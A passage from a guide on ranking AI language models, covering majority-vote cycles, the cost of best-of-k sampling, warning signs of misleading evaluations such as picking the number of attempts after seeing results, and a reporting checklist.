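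If nobody can agree on weights, each pair of systems can be compared by majority vote, with one vote per criterion. P beats Q by two criteria to one, and Q beats R by two to one. Adding a system can't change the result for an existing pair, but the vote ignores the size of the differences and can produce a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a cycle on a logic test, where the vote across accuracy, speed and length of output ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, votes gave a consistent order 81% of the time. When they don't, *Beyond Arrow* suggests reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it.

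Separate rankings for each use avoid these compromises. P ranks first for single outputs, and Q ranks first for users with a selector. But readers have to know which ranking applies to them, and each ranking may be based on less data. Developers can also advertise whichever ranking they win. If five equally good systems appear in ten independent rankings, each system has an 89% chance of coming first in at least one.

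For most decisions, it is best to set a minimum standard for failures that no other strength can make up for, then rank the systems that meet it by their value for the intended use. Publishing the separate scores lets people with other uses make their own ranking.

### The cost of extra attempts

Q needs eight calls to reach 0.92, while P reaches 0.80 with one. The table subtracts the cost of the seven extra calls from Q's score, after converting that cost to the quality scale.

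| How the user works | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Best of eight, extra calls free | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Best of eight, 0.01 per extra call | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best of eight, 0.02 per extra call | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Eight outputs from Q are better than one from P only if each extra call costs less than about 0.017. That cost has to include the selector's work, which can cost more than the calls if a person reads all eight outputs. If the selector captures only half of the possible gain, Q is worth 0.84 before costs, and the limit falls to about 0.006 per extra call.

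Eight outputs from Q may also be too many. If the better half of Q's outputs is roughly normally distributed, the best of three averages about 0.855. Subtracting 0.02 for each of the two extra calls leaves 0.815, which beats both one output from P and eight from Q. For single use, R is also a better choice than P if it costs at least 0.06 less per output.

### Signs of a misleading ranking

A high sampling temperature can make a system look more varied without making it more useful. The usual signs are a mean that falls as the spread grows and a lead in variation that disappears when all systems run at the same temperature. If users can set the temperature, the evaluator should tune it for each system on separate tasks and then compare the scores that matter for the intended use.

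An evaluator who chooses the number of attempts after seeing the results can often choose which system wins. P scores higher than Q on a single output, but Q scores higher with two or more attempts, under the same rough assumption that scores are normally distributed. A report that gives scores for only one number of attempts, k, deserves suspicion, especially if k is an odd choice such as 6 or 37. Plotting the scores for every k up to the largest budget removes that suspicion.

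When the same judge selects an output and scores it, the judge's errors inflate the score. Suppose eight outputs are all worth 0.70 and the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The selected output will score about 0.84 on average. Scoring it again removes the inflation from random error, but not from a steady preference for, say, long answers. If the gain shrinks when a different judge or a person does the scoring, part of it came from using the same judge to select and score.

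Some teams rank a system higher for its variation because a router or memory might use it later, but nobody builds one. A sign of this is a word like "potential" with no budget, date or test on new tasks. Suppose a team picks Q for single outputs because it expects a future router to make Q 0.02 better than P. Until the router exists, the team loses 0.04 per output compared with using P, so each month of delay takes two months with the working router to recover. The team should use P until an adaptation test shows a gain.

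### Reporting checklist

Li and colleagues offer a template for publishing the settings behind a score. They warn that an evaluator can still choose favourable settings and disclose them, so evaluators should also report what they fixed in advance.

- **Use:** who will use the outputs, the payoff rule, the number of attempts, and any floor, all fixed before scoring.
- **Systems:** model versions, prompts, tools, temperature and computing budget.
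- **Data:** the number of tasks, how they are related, the types and strengths of stress, and the runs and judgements per task.
- **Scores:** each criterion separately, with confidence intervals and the rate of rare bad outputs.
- **Differences:** paired intervals on both sides of any inversion, the correction for multiple comparisons, and ranges of ranks or tiers.
- **Stability:** which settings and seeds the evaluator tried, and how often the order changed.
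- **Judging:** what selected the outputs, what scored them, and how well the scorer agrees with people.
- **Cost:** calls, selection and human checking, with the price at which the choice would change.
- **Adaptation:** whether any system has actually improved, on which new tasks, and with what budget.
- **Decision:** the chosen system, the rule that chose it, and the uses for which another system would be better.
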